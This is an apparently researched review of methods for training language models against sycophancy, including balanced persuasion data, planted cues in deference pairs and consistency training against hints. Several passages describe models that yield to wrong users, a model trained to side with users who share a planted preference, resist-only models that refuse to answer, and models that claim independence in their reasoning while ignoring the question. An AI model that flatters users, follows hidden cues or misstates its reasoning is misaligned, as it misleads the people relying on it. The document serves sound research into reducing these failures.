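The experiment is an extreme case, because knowing the truth didn't help the model in training. In a flawed set of deference pairs, the deciding fact always predicts the correct response and the cue only usually does, so the model has at least some reason to learn the fact. The project shows that a model can learn to ignore a fact it knows. The researcher estimates that the training cost only about $6.

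### Why hemisphere was different

After training on a planted rule based on age or gender, the model almost never agreed with the class it had learned to contradict, but when the rule was based on hemisphere, it still agreed with that class about half the time.

The researcher suggests that people often discuss age and gender online but rarely discuss hemispheres, so the model already has associations with age and gender that training can bring out. That would fit the evidence from the tool-use experiment that models learn a cue more easily when its meaning suits the behavior. But the associations would have to work less directly here, because siding with young users went against the model's existing tendency. Before training, it agreed with old users 100% of the time in the easy test and with young users 75% of the time. Hemisphere may also be harder to detect than age, if the model has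 to infer it from a place name.

A fault in the test data seems at least as likely. In the hard test, users from the hemisphere in question were always right, so both a truthful model and a sycophantic one would agree with them every time. Yet before any training, the model agreed with them only about half the time, compared with 100% of the time on the equivalent prompts about age. The training therefore can't explain the difference, and the hemisphere result is weak evidence that some cues are safe to leave in the data.

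### Did the model forget the answers?

The researcher also tested the models on the statements without a user opinion. The original model had answered all of them correctly during filtering, and got 94% right when asked again. (If it answers at random when it doesn't know, about 12% of the statements would have passed the filter by luck.) All three trained models did much worse, and the score of the one trained on gender fell to about a third of its original level.

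The researcher concludes that the training erased the models' knowledge, but they may have kept it without using it. A model that had forgotten the answers would guess, and would score about 50% if the test had equal numbers of true and false statements. A score near one third suggests something else, such as a strong preference for one option on an unbalanced test, or responses that didn't fit the format. The models had also trained only on prompts where the user's opinion decided the answer, so it's unclear what they had learned to do when the prompt contained no opinion.

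Wei and colleagues found no comparable loss on general benchmarks. Their targets were always true, and their filter removed any that the model would label false. In the planted-cue data, about half of the targets were answers that the model could identify as false. Deference pairs with correct labels should be closer to Wei and colleagues' data, so a loss on general benchmarks is less of a concern than the cue itself.

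### A planted cue that stayed put

A later project planted a more complicated cue, which had a narrow effect. In *Helping friends harming foes*, researchers in the fall 2025 round of SPAR, a mentorship program, gave Qwen3-14B a favorite fruit in its instructions. They trained it to agree with users who shared the preference and disagree with users who didn't. The trained model did this on held-back examples of the same kind. But when the preference was about film genres and the questions were about philosophy, its answers didn't differ significantly from those of the original model. The test changed both the type of preference and the subject of the questions, so it's unclear which change mattered.

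The mix of training examples also mattered. When only 25% of them called for agreement, the model didn't learn to distinguish users who shared its preference from those who didn't, and it disagreed more with both. Its agreement rate fell from 83.5% to 69.0% with users who shared its preference, and from 72.0% to 67.0% with the others.

A developer could create such an imbalance by accident. The researchers had Qwen3-14B write its own training responses, and 95.4% of its attempts to agree with political opinions were usable, compared with 39.0% of its attempts to disagree with opinions about language research. If a developer requested equal numbers of two kinds of response with those success rates and discarded the failures, 71% of the remaining examples would teach agreement. Developers therefore need to check the balance after filtering. They also need to check the balance of answer options,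 since some earlier versions of the model had learned to favor option B.

The failure to transfer is partly reassuring, because a cue learned from one kind of example may do little harm elsewhere. But a test on unfamiliar material can miss a cue that the model still uses on familiar material. A developer who trains on database deletions should therefore run the cue-swapped test on database deletions before running it on other tasks.

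## Training models to resist, to accept, or to do both

Developers can cross a cue with the correct behavior only if the training data include both cases where the model should stand firm and cases where it should change its answer. If the data include only cases where it should stand firm, the model can fit them perfectly by never changing its answer. A developer trying to fix sycophancy may want to collect only these cases because they are the ones the model gets wrong.

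In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) show how close a model can come to doing that. They gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and on safety. For the safety questions, the correct option was the safe one. A simulated user then argued against the model's answer for three turns, either by repetition alone or with one of six techniques, such as logic, expert endorsement or an appeal to fear. If the model had answered correctly, the user argued for a wrong option; otherwise, the user argued for the right one.

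They then trained the model with DPO on two versions of the data. The resist-only version preferred replies that rebutted users who were wrong. The balanced version also preferred replies that accepted corrections from users who were right. The table shows how often the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one (user right) or from a right answer to a wrong one (user wrong).

| Training | Safety, user right | Safety, user wrong | Academic, user right | Academic, user wrong |
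|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 94.2% | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| Resist-only | 1.2% | 0.7% | 14.4% | 6.6% |
| Balanced | 70.3% | 14.0% | 89.4% | 73.5% |

On safety questions, the resist-only model rejected nearly every correction, valid or invalid, and didn't learn to tell them apart. The balanced model did learn to, accepting 70% of valid corrections and only 14% of invalid ones.

Balanced training helped much less on the academic questions, where the model still gave way to nearly three quarters of the wrong arguments. This is probably because it didn't know the answers. Before any persuasion, the balanced model answered 89% of the safety questions correctly but only 38% of the academic ones. A model that doesn't know the answer has little besides the user's argument to base its decision on, and a language model had written the arguments for both sides. Wei and colleagues' "foo + bar =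 baz" example illustrates the same problem.

(The next section covers training on hints that are always wrong, and the one after it covers a sweep between stubbornness and gullibility.)

### Building balanced data from conversations

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) introduced Persuasion-Balanced Training, a way to generate both kinds of example automatically. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, discuss a trivia question for up to four turns. Each first answers without seeing the other's answer, because otherwise the second model usually agrees with the first.

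The models then take turns as persuader and listener. The persuader writes several versions of its reply, using appeals to logic, emotion or its own credibility. The listener writes two replies, one under a prompt saying that the other agent is always right and one under a prompt that forbids it to change its answer. The conversation therefore branches into a tree, and a branch ends when the two models agree.

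Every reply in the tree gets a score:

s(reply) = c(reply) + the sum of s over all replies that directly follow it

Here c is 1 if the reply gives the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose one model has correctly answered "Shirley Bassey" and the other argues for Paul McCartney. If the first model disagrees and two correct replies follow, its reply scores 3. If it gives in, its reply scores 0 and the branch ends.

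These two replies are siblings: they continue the same conversation. If their answers really differ, the higher-scoring one becomes the preferred response and the other the rejected one. This produced 3,554 training pairs.

Taken literally, the formula can also reward a model that is wrong for refusing correction. Accepting the correction scores 1 and ends the branch. If the model refuses, the other model can repeat the right answer several times, and each repetition adds a point. This can't happen on the last turn because no replies follow it.

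More pairs favored resisting than accepting, so the researchers discarded the surplus. They then ran SFT on the preferred replies, followed by DPO on the pairs.

Balancing also removes a cue in the responses. In a resist-only set, the preferred reply will usually be generated with the prompt that forbids changing the answer, so DPO can succeed by teaching the model to sound stubborn. In a balanced set, that prompt produces about as many rejected replies as preferred ones. The two fixed replies about the backup report, in the section on style, remove the same cue by hand.

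### One-sided and balanced training compared

The researchers tested the models on new trivia conversations. In half of them, the model had given a correct answer and the other agent proposed a wrong one. In the other half, these roles were reversed. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Model right at first | Model wrong at first | Overall |
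|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept-only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resist-only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

A model that never changed its answer would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second, or 50% overall. The resist-only model scored lower overall, and on average it wasn't even better at defending correct answers. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report that some resist-only runs produced a model that refused to answer questions at all.

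Over-correction is clearer in the smaller models. Resist-only training raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 25% to 65% when its first answer was right, and lowered it from 66% to 22% when its first answer was wrong. Accept-only training changed the smaller models much less, probably because they already accepted most of what the other agent proposed.

Tests in which the user is always wrong can hide this damage. When a user replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the accuracy of the original 70B model fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. The resist-only model lost only 0.4 points, but its accuracy was only 43.9% before the user replied. The balanced model started at 73.2% and ended at 73.4%.

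In a separate test, an adversary argued for false claims over several rounds. The original model adopted them 61% of the time, the balanced model 23% and the resist-only model 15%. A developer who ran only this test would choose the resist-only model.

The balanced model also did better in open discussion, where neither model was told to persuade or resist. The researchers paired a 70B model with an untrained 8B model and varied which one spoke first. With an untrained 70B model, the order mattered because the weaker model could worsen the stronger one's performance. The difference in performance between the two orders was 82% as large as the original gap in ability between the models, compared with 18% after balanced training.

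### What makes the trained model change its answer

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what determined whether the balanced 8B model changed its answer. They took test conversations in which the other agent proposed a different answer, and the model either adopted it or repeated its own. A logistic regression predicted the outcome from six features:

- the model's probability for its own answer
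- its probability for the proposed answer
- how much the untrained model's answers varied over 20 attempts
- how confident the model's previous reply sounded
- how confident the other agent sounded
- whether the proposed answer was correct

The regression predicted 96.4% of the outcomes, and 95.9% when it used only the two probabilities. No other feature, including how confident either side sounded, was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the model compares the two answers and adopts the one it finds more plausible.

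This is encouraging for anyone worried about tone as a cue, but without a matching regression for the untrained model, we can't tell whether training removed an effect of confidence or there was never one. The result is also less informative if the researchers measured the model's probabilities after it had read the other agent's argument, because those probabilities would then be almost a direct measure of its decision.

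In the backup scenario, the model can't know from its training whether a backup exists, so it needs to learn to use the report. Plausibility would be a poor guide because most companies keep backups, and an agent that relied on plausibility would tend to believe a user who said there was one.

### Pressure and evidence as separate tests

Ma and colleagues set a harder task. In Persuasion-Balanced Training, accepting a correct answer counts as a success even if the argument for it was an empty appeal to emotion. Ma and colleagues instead distinguish users who supply evidence from users who don't, and measure two rates:

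unsupported yielding = correct first answers abandoned under pressure / all correct first answers

rational updating = wrong first answers corrected after evidence / all wrong first answers

To apply pressure, the user names a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. The evidence is a short note supporting the right answer, such as a Wikipedia extract or a worked solution. A good model has a low rate of unsupported yielding and a high rate of rational updating.

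The study used DPO to train four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One version of the training data taught the models only to resist pressure, another taught them only to update their answers, and a third combined both. The tests covered common misconceptions, obscure people and places, fact-checking, and algebra.

As described in the first section, Llama-3.1-8B's updating on fact-checking questions fell by 49 points. In that test, the user presented the evidence as a personal claim. When the same text appeared as a reference note, updating fell by 54 points. The table shows how both rates changed for this model in the reference-note version, in percentage points.

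| Questions | Resist-only: yielding | Resist-only: updating | Joint: yielding | Joint: updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure people and places | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Algebra | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

One-sided data doesn't always cause over-correction. On questions about obscure people and places, the resist-only model became better at using evidence, perhaps because the note often contains the answer and the model can copy it. In contrast, a fact-checking question has only two possible answers, so giving way to pressure and responding to evidence both mean switching to the other answer. Training against one of these behaviors may therefore more easily suppress the other.

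Joint training repaired the damage on fact-checking but made the model yield more on algebra. It improved one measure and worsened another in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question type, and worsened no measure in the other 9. SFT on the preferred responses alone gave a similar result, with trade-offs in 6 of the 16.

The seven trade-offs vary in severity because any decline counts as one. On fact-checking, Gemma-3-4B's yielding fell by 15.4 points and its updating from reference notes by only 0.5, while Llama-3.2-3B's updating fell by 24.3 points. Three of the seven trade-offs came from Qwen3-8B, which already seldom yielded before training. Even resist-only DPO made that model yield more on all four types of question, so its problems can't come only from combining the two goals.

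The nine better results also call for some caution. All the pressure messages included "Are you sure?", and the reference notes came with the words "Here is a reference note", so a model could learn when to update from these phrases without judging the evidence. However, when the evidence instead began with "I think", as the pressure messages did, joint training still increased Llama-3.1's updating by 10 to 20 points on three of the four types of question, which counts against this explanation. No note was misleading, so believing every note would also work. A test with misleading or irrelevant notes would better show whether the model judges the evidence.

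### Shared parts inside the model

Resisting pressure may be hard to separate from using evidence because both depend on some of the same parts of the model. Ma and colleagues estimated how much each neuron contributed to a model's response to pressure and to its response to evidence, then compared the 50 most important neurons for each. On the misconception questions, the two sets shared 32 to 45 neurons, depending on the model, while two random sets of 50 would almost never share any.

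To test whether such components matter, the researchers copied their activity from a conversation with pressure or evidence into one without it. On the questions about obscure people and places, copying the top 5,000 components reproduced 63% to 85% of the shift in the model's preference between the right and wrong answers. Copying random components had almost no effect.

They also calculated the average direction in which pressure and evidence each changed the model's internal state. The two directions had a cosine similarity between 0.40 and 0.84, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Removing the shared part before steering the models with them helped somewhat. On the misconception questions, the number of steering settings that improved updating without increasing yielding rose from 5 to 10 out of 36.

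However, both calculations compare a conversation with a follow-up message to one without. Some of the overlap could come from reading any second message, or from choosing between the same two answers. A comparison with a neutral follow-up, such as "Please answer again", would help rule this out.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* provides stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the model and included better controls. They looked for the weights whose removal would most reduce sycophancy without affecting ordinary answers, then set 1,000 of them, out of billions in the model, to zero. On new questions, this lowered the rate at which users talked Llama-3.1-8B out of correct answers from 57% to 38%. The change left general abilities largely intact, and removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect.

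The change also made the models less responsive to reliable sources such as textbooks and experts, although the examples used to choose the weights included no such sources. The table shows, in log-odds, how far a claim moved each model toward the claimed answer.

| Claim | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User gives a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
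| Reliable source gives the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

Llama's response to correct claims from reliable sources fell by 53%, and its response to wrong claims from users fell by 35%, so the change reduced useful updating more than sycophancy. For Qwen, the figures were 25% and 42%, which is a better result but still a loss of useful updating.

The researchers then chose weights again using only claims from reliable sources. In Llama, 39% of these weights were also in the sycophancy set, and in Qwen 30% were. When the researchers repeated the sycophancy selection with different examples, the matches were 85% and 70%, while about 1% of the weights chosen for recalling facts matched. The two behaviors share some weights but far from all of them, so training may be able to change one without the other.

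### Do less sycophantic models also learn less from evidence?

The same study compared two tendencies across models: how often each model adopted an answer suggested by the user, and how often it adopted one from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy. The model had answered half of the questions incorrectly, and on those the suggestion was right. On the other half, the suggestion was wrong.

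Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the trustworthy source's answer 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. The two open-weight models in the comparison showed the same pattern, so the models that looked least sycophantic were also the least likely to adopt the trustworthy source's answer.

With so few models, this doesn't show that the two tendencies have a common cause. A model that is more confident in its first answers will resist claims more, whoever makes them. The first section's comparison with and without countermeasures holds that confidence constant because it compares each model with itself. The correlation there was almost as strong among the frontier models (0.87) as among the open-weight ones.

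It's also debatable whether Opus 5's low figure is a fault. The trustworthy source was wrong on half of the questions, and a model that knew the answer would have been right to reject the source's answer. The paper judges updates by the support available at the time, not by whether they turn out to be correct. By that standard, a model should give weight to a good textbook even when the textbook is wrong, though how much depends on how sure the model has reason to be of its own answer.

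The test may exaggerate the trade-off because the models had to reply with only an option's letter. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that the measured trade-off between giving way and correcting oneself depends on how much a model can write before it answers. When a model has room to reason, even a challenge that contains no information can prompt it to find its own mistake.

### Why balance worked better in one study

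Balanced training looks like a success in Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' study and only a partial success in Ma and colleagues', partly because the two studies counted results differently. In the first study, Persuasion-Balanced Training raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 25% to 53% when its first answer was right, but lowered it from 66% to 59% when its first answer was wrong. Ma and colleagues would count that as a trade-off. It was the only one among the three models, which isn't so different from the 7 of 16 in their own study.

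Another possible explanation is that Ma and colleagues' joint data weren't balanced. For Llama-3.1-8B, they contained 336 pairs about resisting pressure and 875 about updating. This could explain why that model yielded more on algebra, but it doesn't fit the other models well. Llama-3.2-3B had 233 pairs about resisting and 986 about updating, yet it became much worse at updating on fact-checking. Qwen3-8B had more pairs about resisting, yet it yielded more on three of the four types of question. (These totals cover all the question types, and the proportions may differ within each one.)

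A more likely reason is that the tasks require different skills. In the trivia conversations, a model that can identify the more plausible of two answers can use that one skill both to resist and to accept. Ma and colleagues' models had to ignore a message with no evidence and also understand a note, which sometimes contained a worked algebra solution. Getting better at one doesn't necessarily help with the other. Tan and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since balanced training worked well where the model could usually answer correctly and poorly where it couldn't.

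The training procedures also differed. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used SFT before DPO, and chose the final version of each balanced model by its results on a balanced validation set. They chose the resist-only models using only examples of resistance, which would not have revealed over-correction. No experiment has tested these differences one at a time, so it's uncertain how much each matters.

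Training on equal numbers of right and wrong users may not be enough either. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models with about 7 billion parameters on Wei and colleagues' synthetic data. For 1,000 questions that the models had answered incorrectly, a user then suggested the right answer, adding "I am not sure". The fine-tuned models accepted only 27% to 47% of these corrections. When the researchers prompted the models to reason step by step instead of fine-tuning them, the models accepted 61% to 75%, but this prompt did little to reduce sycophancy and often made it worse.

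Users in Wei and colleagues' data are right half the time, but as the previous section explained, a model can fit the data without ever learning from those users. The users in the test gave no reason for their suggestions and said they were unsure, so rejecting the suggestions was sometimes reasonable.

A set of deference pairs therefore needs cases where the model should change its mind, as well as equal numbers of comply and push-back examples. In the backup scenario, the model could first decline to delete a database because the only backup is on the same volume. The user then objects and attaches a new backup log. In the comply half, the log shows a tested copy on separate storage, while in the push-back half it shows another untested copy on the same volume. The objection is worded the same in both halves, so the model has to read the log to know whether to change its decision.

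## Training models to ignore a hint

A user can suggest an answer without giving any evidence, for example by writing "I believe the answer is B". Unlike a backup log, such a hint contains nothing the model can check. Researchers have tried two main ways to make models rely less on hints. One rewards the model for right answers on data where the hints are right only half the time. The other trains the model to answer a prompt that contains a hint as it would answer the same prompt without one.

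Both methods reduce how often a wrong hint misleads the model. But a model can avoid being misled by ignoring every hint, and then it doesn't benefit from correct ones. A model that evaluated hints would check each suggested answer against the question.

### Hints that are right half the time

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced Epistemic Independence Training (EIT) in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*. They used RL to train two small Qwen3 models on 4,637 exam questions in mathematics, physics, law and chemistry, each with two possible answers. Every prompt included a claim about popular opinion, such as "90% of people believe option X is better". The claim pointed to the right answer in half the prompts and the wrong one in the other half, so following it was no better than guessing.

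The reward is the sum of 0.1 for showing reasoning and giving a readable answer, 1 for being right, and a third amount that depends on the hint.

| Hint | Model's answer | Format | Correctness | Hint adjustment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 0.1 | 1 | +0.5 | 1.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong, follows the hint | 0.1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Right | Right, agrees with the hint | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
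| Right | Wrong, rejects the hint | 0.1 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

When a hint is correct, Wang and colleagues give the model only the usual reward for a correct answer. They add no reward for agreeing with the hint, because that could teach the model to follow every hint.

They argue that the best policy under this reward is to ignore the hint. That is true for a model that knows every answer, which earns 1.35 on average. But a model that knows none of the answers does best by always contradicting the hint, which earns 0.70, compared with about 0.53 for guessing and 0.35 for always following the hint. Although the data are balanced, the reward favors contradicting the hint, because choosing the right answer over the wrong one is worth 2.0 when the hint is wrong and only 1.3 when it is right. A model that maximized this reward would follow a hint only if it were more than about 61% sure that the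 hinted answer was right. Raising the penalty for rejecting a correct hint from 0.3 to 1 would remove this bias.

### Training on wrong hints only

Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on wrong hints alone. The table shows stability, the share of test questions on which adding a hint did not change the model's choice.

| Training | Stability under wrong hints | Stability under right hints |
|---|---|---|
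| None | 63.6% | 90.4% |
| Wrong hints only | 84.2% | 71.2% |
| Hints right half the time | 80.0% | 89.7% |

When there are two options and the hint is always wrong, the model can get every answer right by choosing the other option, without reading the question. This again leads to over-correction. Compared with a model given balanced training, one trained only on wrong hints scored 4 points higher when the hint was wrong and more than 18 points lower when it was right.

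A model that moves from a wrong answer to a right one counts as unstable, so stability doesn't measure accuracy. The balanced model looks better on accuracy. Before training, a right hint raised accuracy by 6.8 points compared with no hint, and a wrong hint lowered it by 6.9. After balanced training, a right hint raised it by 7.5 points, while a wrong hint lowered it by only 1.1. The model therefore seems to have become more selective about popular-opinion hints, and the tilt in the reward did no visible harm there.

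Balancing the hints wasn't enough by itself. When Wang and colleagues removed the hint adjustment from the reward, stability under wrong hints reached only 65.8%, barely above the untrained model's. A model that already relies on a cue may be slow to stop, even after training on balanced data.

### Hints of other kinds

The model trained only on claims about popular opinion, so other kinds of hint test whether it learned to ignore hints in general. Results were mixed for expert endorsements, such as "Field experts recommend option X". Stability under wrong endorsements rose from 68.5% to 72.9%. But the model had also become better at the questions themselves, and a wrong endorsement left it 3.9 points below its accuracy without a hint before training and 8.8 points below afterwards. On a ten-option version of the test, a wrong endorsement still changed the trained model's answer about half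 the time.

In a separate test where all the endorsements were right, they raised accuracy by 7.3 points before training and 12.7 points afterwards. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model verifies endorsements instead of rejecting them all. But a bare endorsement contains no evidence to verify. The model may just be following experts when it is unsure, which would also explain why wrong endorsements hurt its accuracy more.

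The largest reported improvement was on irrelevant personal details, such as a remark that someone collects stamps, where stability rose from 40.6% to 79.7%. The 40.6% baseline looks doubtful because the same untrained model kept at least 90% of its answers when the researchers added such remarks to questions from two other benchmarks. The model's four baseline scores on this test are also almost identical to those on the validation set, which covers different subjects.

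EIT did not reduce the model's preference for the first option. When the right answer came first, the trained model chose it 90.4% of the time. When it came second, accuracy was 40.9%, down from 47.7% before training. (If the ordinary test had put the right answer first and second equally often, these figures would imply an accuracy of about 66% without a hint, not the reported 84.4%. Either the right answer usually came first or the order test used different questions.)

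Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) reported a similar failure in an earlier paper, *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They trained GPT-3.5 to resist a user's suggested answer, but this barely changed how sensitive the model was to the order of the options. They suggest this is because option order adds no text to the prompt that the model could learn to ignore. A developer has to vary the order of the options independently of the correct response, because making one cue useless does not remove the others.

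### Talk of independence without reasoning

For comparison, Wang and colleagues used SFT on the same hinted questions, with target responses that contained correct reasoning. They then examined 50 samples of reasoning from each method.

| Training | Uses relevant knowledge | Checks the answer | Talks about being independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 45% | 15% |
| SFT | 12% | 12% | 89% |
| EIT | 87% | 91% | 72% |

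In one example, the task was to find the smallest perfect square with three different prime factors. The prompt included a hint that 61 people believed the answer was 900, which is correct (900 = 2² × 3² × 5²). The SFT model wrote that it should not let popular opinion influence its judgment, then chose 100 without factoring either number. On a physics question, it wrote much the same about expert authority, then chose the experts' wrong answer. The model stated its independence both when it rejected a correct hint and when it followed a wrong one, so these statements don't indicate how it reached its answers.

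If many SFT target responses contain a similar sentence about independence, the model can easily learn to reproduce that sentence without reading the question, whereas the calculation that follows is different every time. Wang and colleagues offer this explanation only tentatively, because SFT and EIT differ in several ways. SFT's effect on answers depended on the model. It cut the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy without hints from 84.3% to 52.1%, close to guessing. The 4-billion-parameter model did much better, with 80.5% accuracy under wrong popular-opinion hints, compared with 83.3% for EIT.

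In a deference pair, opening the push-back response with "I shouldn't let your confidence sway me" would therefore be as bad as opening it with a stock apology.

### Answering as if the hint weren't there

Consistency training takes the model's own behavior without the hint as the target. It needs no answer key, which is useful when nobody knows the right answer or checking it is expensive. Researchers have developed four versions:

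- **Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT)** matches the text of the answer. The model answers a question without a hint, and SFT then teaches it to give that answer when the prompt contains one. Chua and colleagues introduced this method.
- **Activation consistency training (ACT)** matches the model's activations, or hidden states. As the model reads the question after a hint, training pulls them toward those it had without the hint. It comes from Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*.
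- **Attention consistency training (AttCT)**, from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), matches attention, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier word.
- **Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT)**, from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), uses RL to match how often the model gives the hinted answer. It leaves the model free to mention the hint in its reasoning.

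The reward in RMCT shows most clearly what all four aim for:

reward = −(p − p₀)(y − p)

Here p is how often the model gives the hinted answer when it sees the hint, and p₀ is how often it does so without the hint. The value of y is 1 if a response gives the hinted answer and 0 if it doesn't. If the hint raises the rate from 30% to 70%, a response that gives the hinted answer earns −0.12, and any other response earns +0.28. Training lowers the rate until it is back at 30%. The formula doesn't depend on whether the hinted answer is right.

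In early tests on GPT-3.5, BCT cut the effect of a suggested wrong answer from 23 percentage points to 3 on new tasks. It reduced the average effect of eight other biases from 43 points to 27, compared with 38 for a control model trained on the same kind of answers without hints. Irpan and colleagues reduced sycophancy in several Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But these tests used only wrong hints, so a model that ignored every hint would have done as well as one that assessed each hint.

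### Right hints lose as much as wrong ones

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared the four methods under the same conditions. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,213 multiple-choice questions, with a suggested answer at the start of every prompt. All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less often, which is the usual measure of success. On new questions that Gemma could answer correctly without a suggestion, a wrong one misled it 49% of the time before training and 9% to 26% afterwards, depending on the method. For Llama, the rate fell from 56% to between 4% and 35%.

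Some of this improvement did not come from training with hints. As a control, Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma on the same answers without the hints and got two thirds of BCT's improvement. The same control made Llama slightly easier to mislead.

They then took questions that a model answered wrongly without a hint both before and after training. For each question, they compared a hint naming the right answer with a hint naming a different wrong answer. The table shows how often the model gave the hinted answer.

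| Model and method | Right hint: before → after | Wrong hint: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% |
| Gemma, ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% |
| Llama, BCT | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| Llama, ACT | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Llama, AttCT | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Llama, RMCT | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

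Right hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones in every row. Before training, the models followed right hints only 2 to 10 points more often than wrong ones. They had shown little ability to judge hints on these questions, so what training removed was mostly deference.

It's debatable whether ignoring these hints was a mistake. They contained no evidence, and only 239 of the 1,213 training hints were right, so a model that can't recognize the right answer when a hint points to it has no good reason to trust them. But real users are often right more than a fifth of the time.

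The target behavior in EIT and consistency training differs only when the model's answer without the hint is wrong.

| Answer without the hint | Hint | EIT rewards | Consistency training teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The right answer | The right answer |
| Right | Wrong | The right answer | The right answer |
| Wrong | Right | Switching to the right answer | Keeping the wrong answer |
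| Wrong | Wrong | The right answer | Keeping the wrong answer |

The third row is common when a model is weak. Of the 239 correct hints in the training data, the BCT target contradicted 144 for Gemma and 114 for Llama, because the model had answered those questions differently without the hint. SFT on those examples directly teaches the model to reject correct hints.

### When the hint moves

Every hint in Gupta and colleagues' training data came before the question. A model can fit such data by learning to ignore only what comes first, which makes the hint's position a kind of shortcut. To test for this, Gupta and colleagues put the same hints in four places. The table shows how much of the model's tendency to follow wrong hints each method removed. A negative number means the model followed wrong hints more after training than before.

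| Model and method | Before the question | Before the options | After the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95.1% | 88.5% | 40.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemma, ACT | 92.0% | 79.1% | 12.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91.2% | 78.4% | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92.4% | 91.8% | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| Llama, BCT | 72.0% | 45.5% | −15.2% | −20.7% |
| Llama, ACT | 92.5% | 69.8% | 9.5% | 7.1% |
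| Llama, AttCT | 92.0% | 66.5% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Llama, RMCT | 97.3% | 92.3% | 74.7% | 61.5% |

RMCT on Llama kept most of its effect wherever the hint was placed. Gemma's RMCT results look similar but are misleading, because the model had learned to answer D on about half of all questions, which makes it appear to resist hints for any other letter. After correcting for this, Gupta and colleagues estimate that RMCT removed only 18% of the hint's influence on Gemma when the hint came just after the options and 10% when it came at the end.

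Even among hints that had been about equally persuasive before training, ACT on Llama removed 82% of the effect of early hints and only 17% of the effect of late ones. The pattern therefore isn't explained by late hints having been more persuasive to begin with. Putting hints in new positions mattered much more than rewording them.

One possible explanation is that language models read from left to right. A hint at the start can affect how the model processes every word of the question, while a hint after the options cannot. Training on early hints may therefore mainly teach the model to ignore the hint while processing the question, which does not help when the hint comes later.

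Tests of the models' internals fit this explanation. Earlier work identified a small circuit of attention heads (the parts of a model that pass information between words) that carries a hint to the answer. Some of these heads pick up the hinted letter, and others pass its influence on. Gupta and colleagues took the cases where a hint still caused a mistake and reset these heads to the values they had without the hint. This corrected 60% to 91% of the mistakes, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%, so the circuit still worked after training.

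They also copied the trained models' attention weights into the original models, one group of layers at a time. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two groups before the circuit reproduced roughly half to three quarters of the improvement, while copying the layers after it reproduced at most 8%. These methods seem to reduce how much of the hint reaches the circuit, so a hint that reaches it another way can still change the answer.

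### Attempts at repair

Gupta and colleagues tried several changes to BCT, two of which altered the targets so that the model would sometimes learn to accept a hint.

The Bayes version treats every hint as having the same fixed probability of being right, and shifts the model's own answers toward the hint by Bayes' rule. Suppose a question has four options, and the model chooses one of them 20% of the time. If a hint names that option and the assumed probability is 80%, the option appears in 75% of the targets. The gold version uses the answer key to keep targets that are right, correct wrong targets when the hint is right, and drop the other examples.

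Another version put the training hints in all four positions. The last version kept every hint at the start but applied the loss only to the model's response, whereas standard BCT also trains on the prompt. The table shows the results for Gemma. The first two columns show how much less often the model followed right and wrong hints, averaged over all positions, and the last two show how much of its tendency to follow wrong hints disappeared.

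| Version of BCT | Right hints (points) | Wrong hints (points) | Removed at the start | Removed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −38.4 | −30.4 | 95.1% | 18.0% |
| Bayes, 80% | −27.6 | −19.1 | 86.6% | 7.7% |
| Gold | −24.3 | −22.9 | 84.2% | 3.7% |
| Varied positions | −66.8 | −53.4 | 90.2% | 93.2% |
| Response only | −65.2 | −56.5 | 98.0% | 85.2% |

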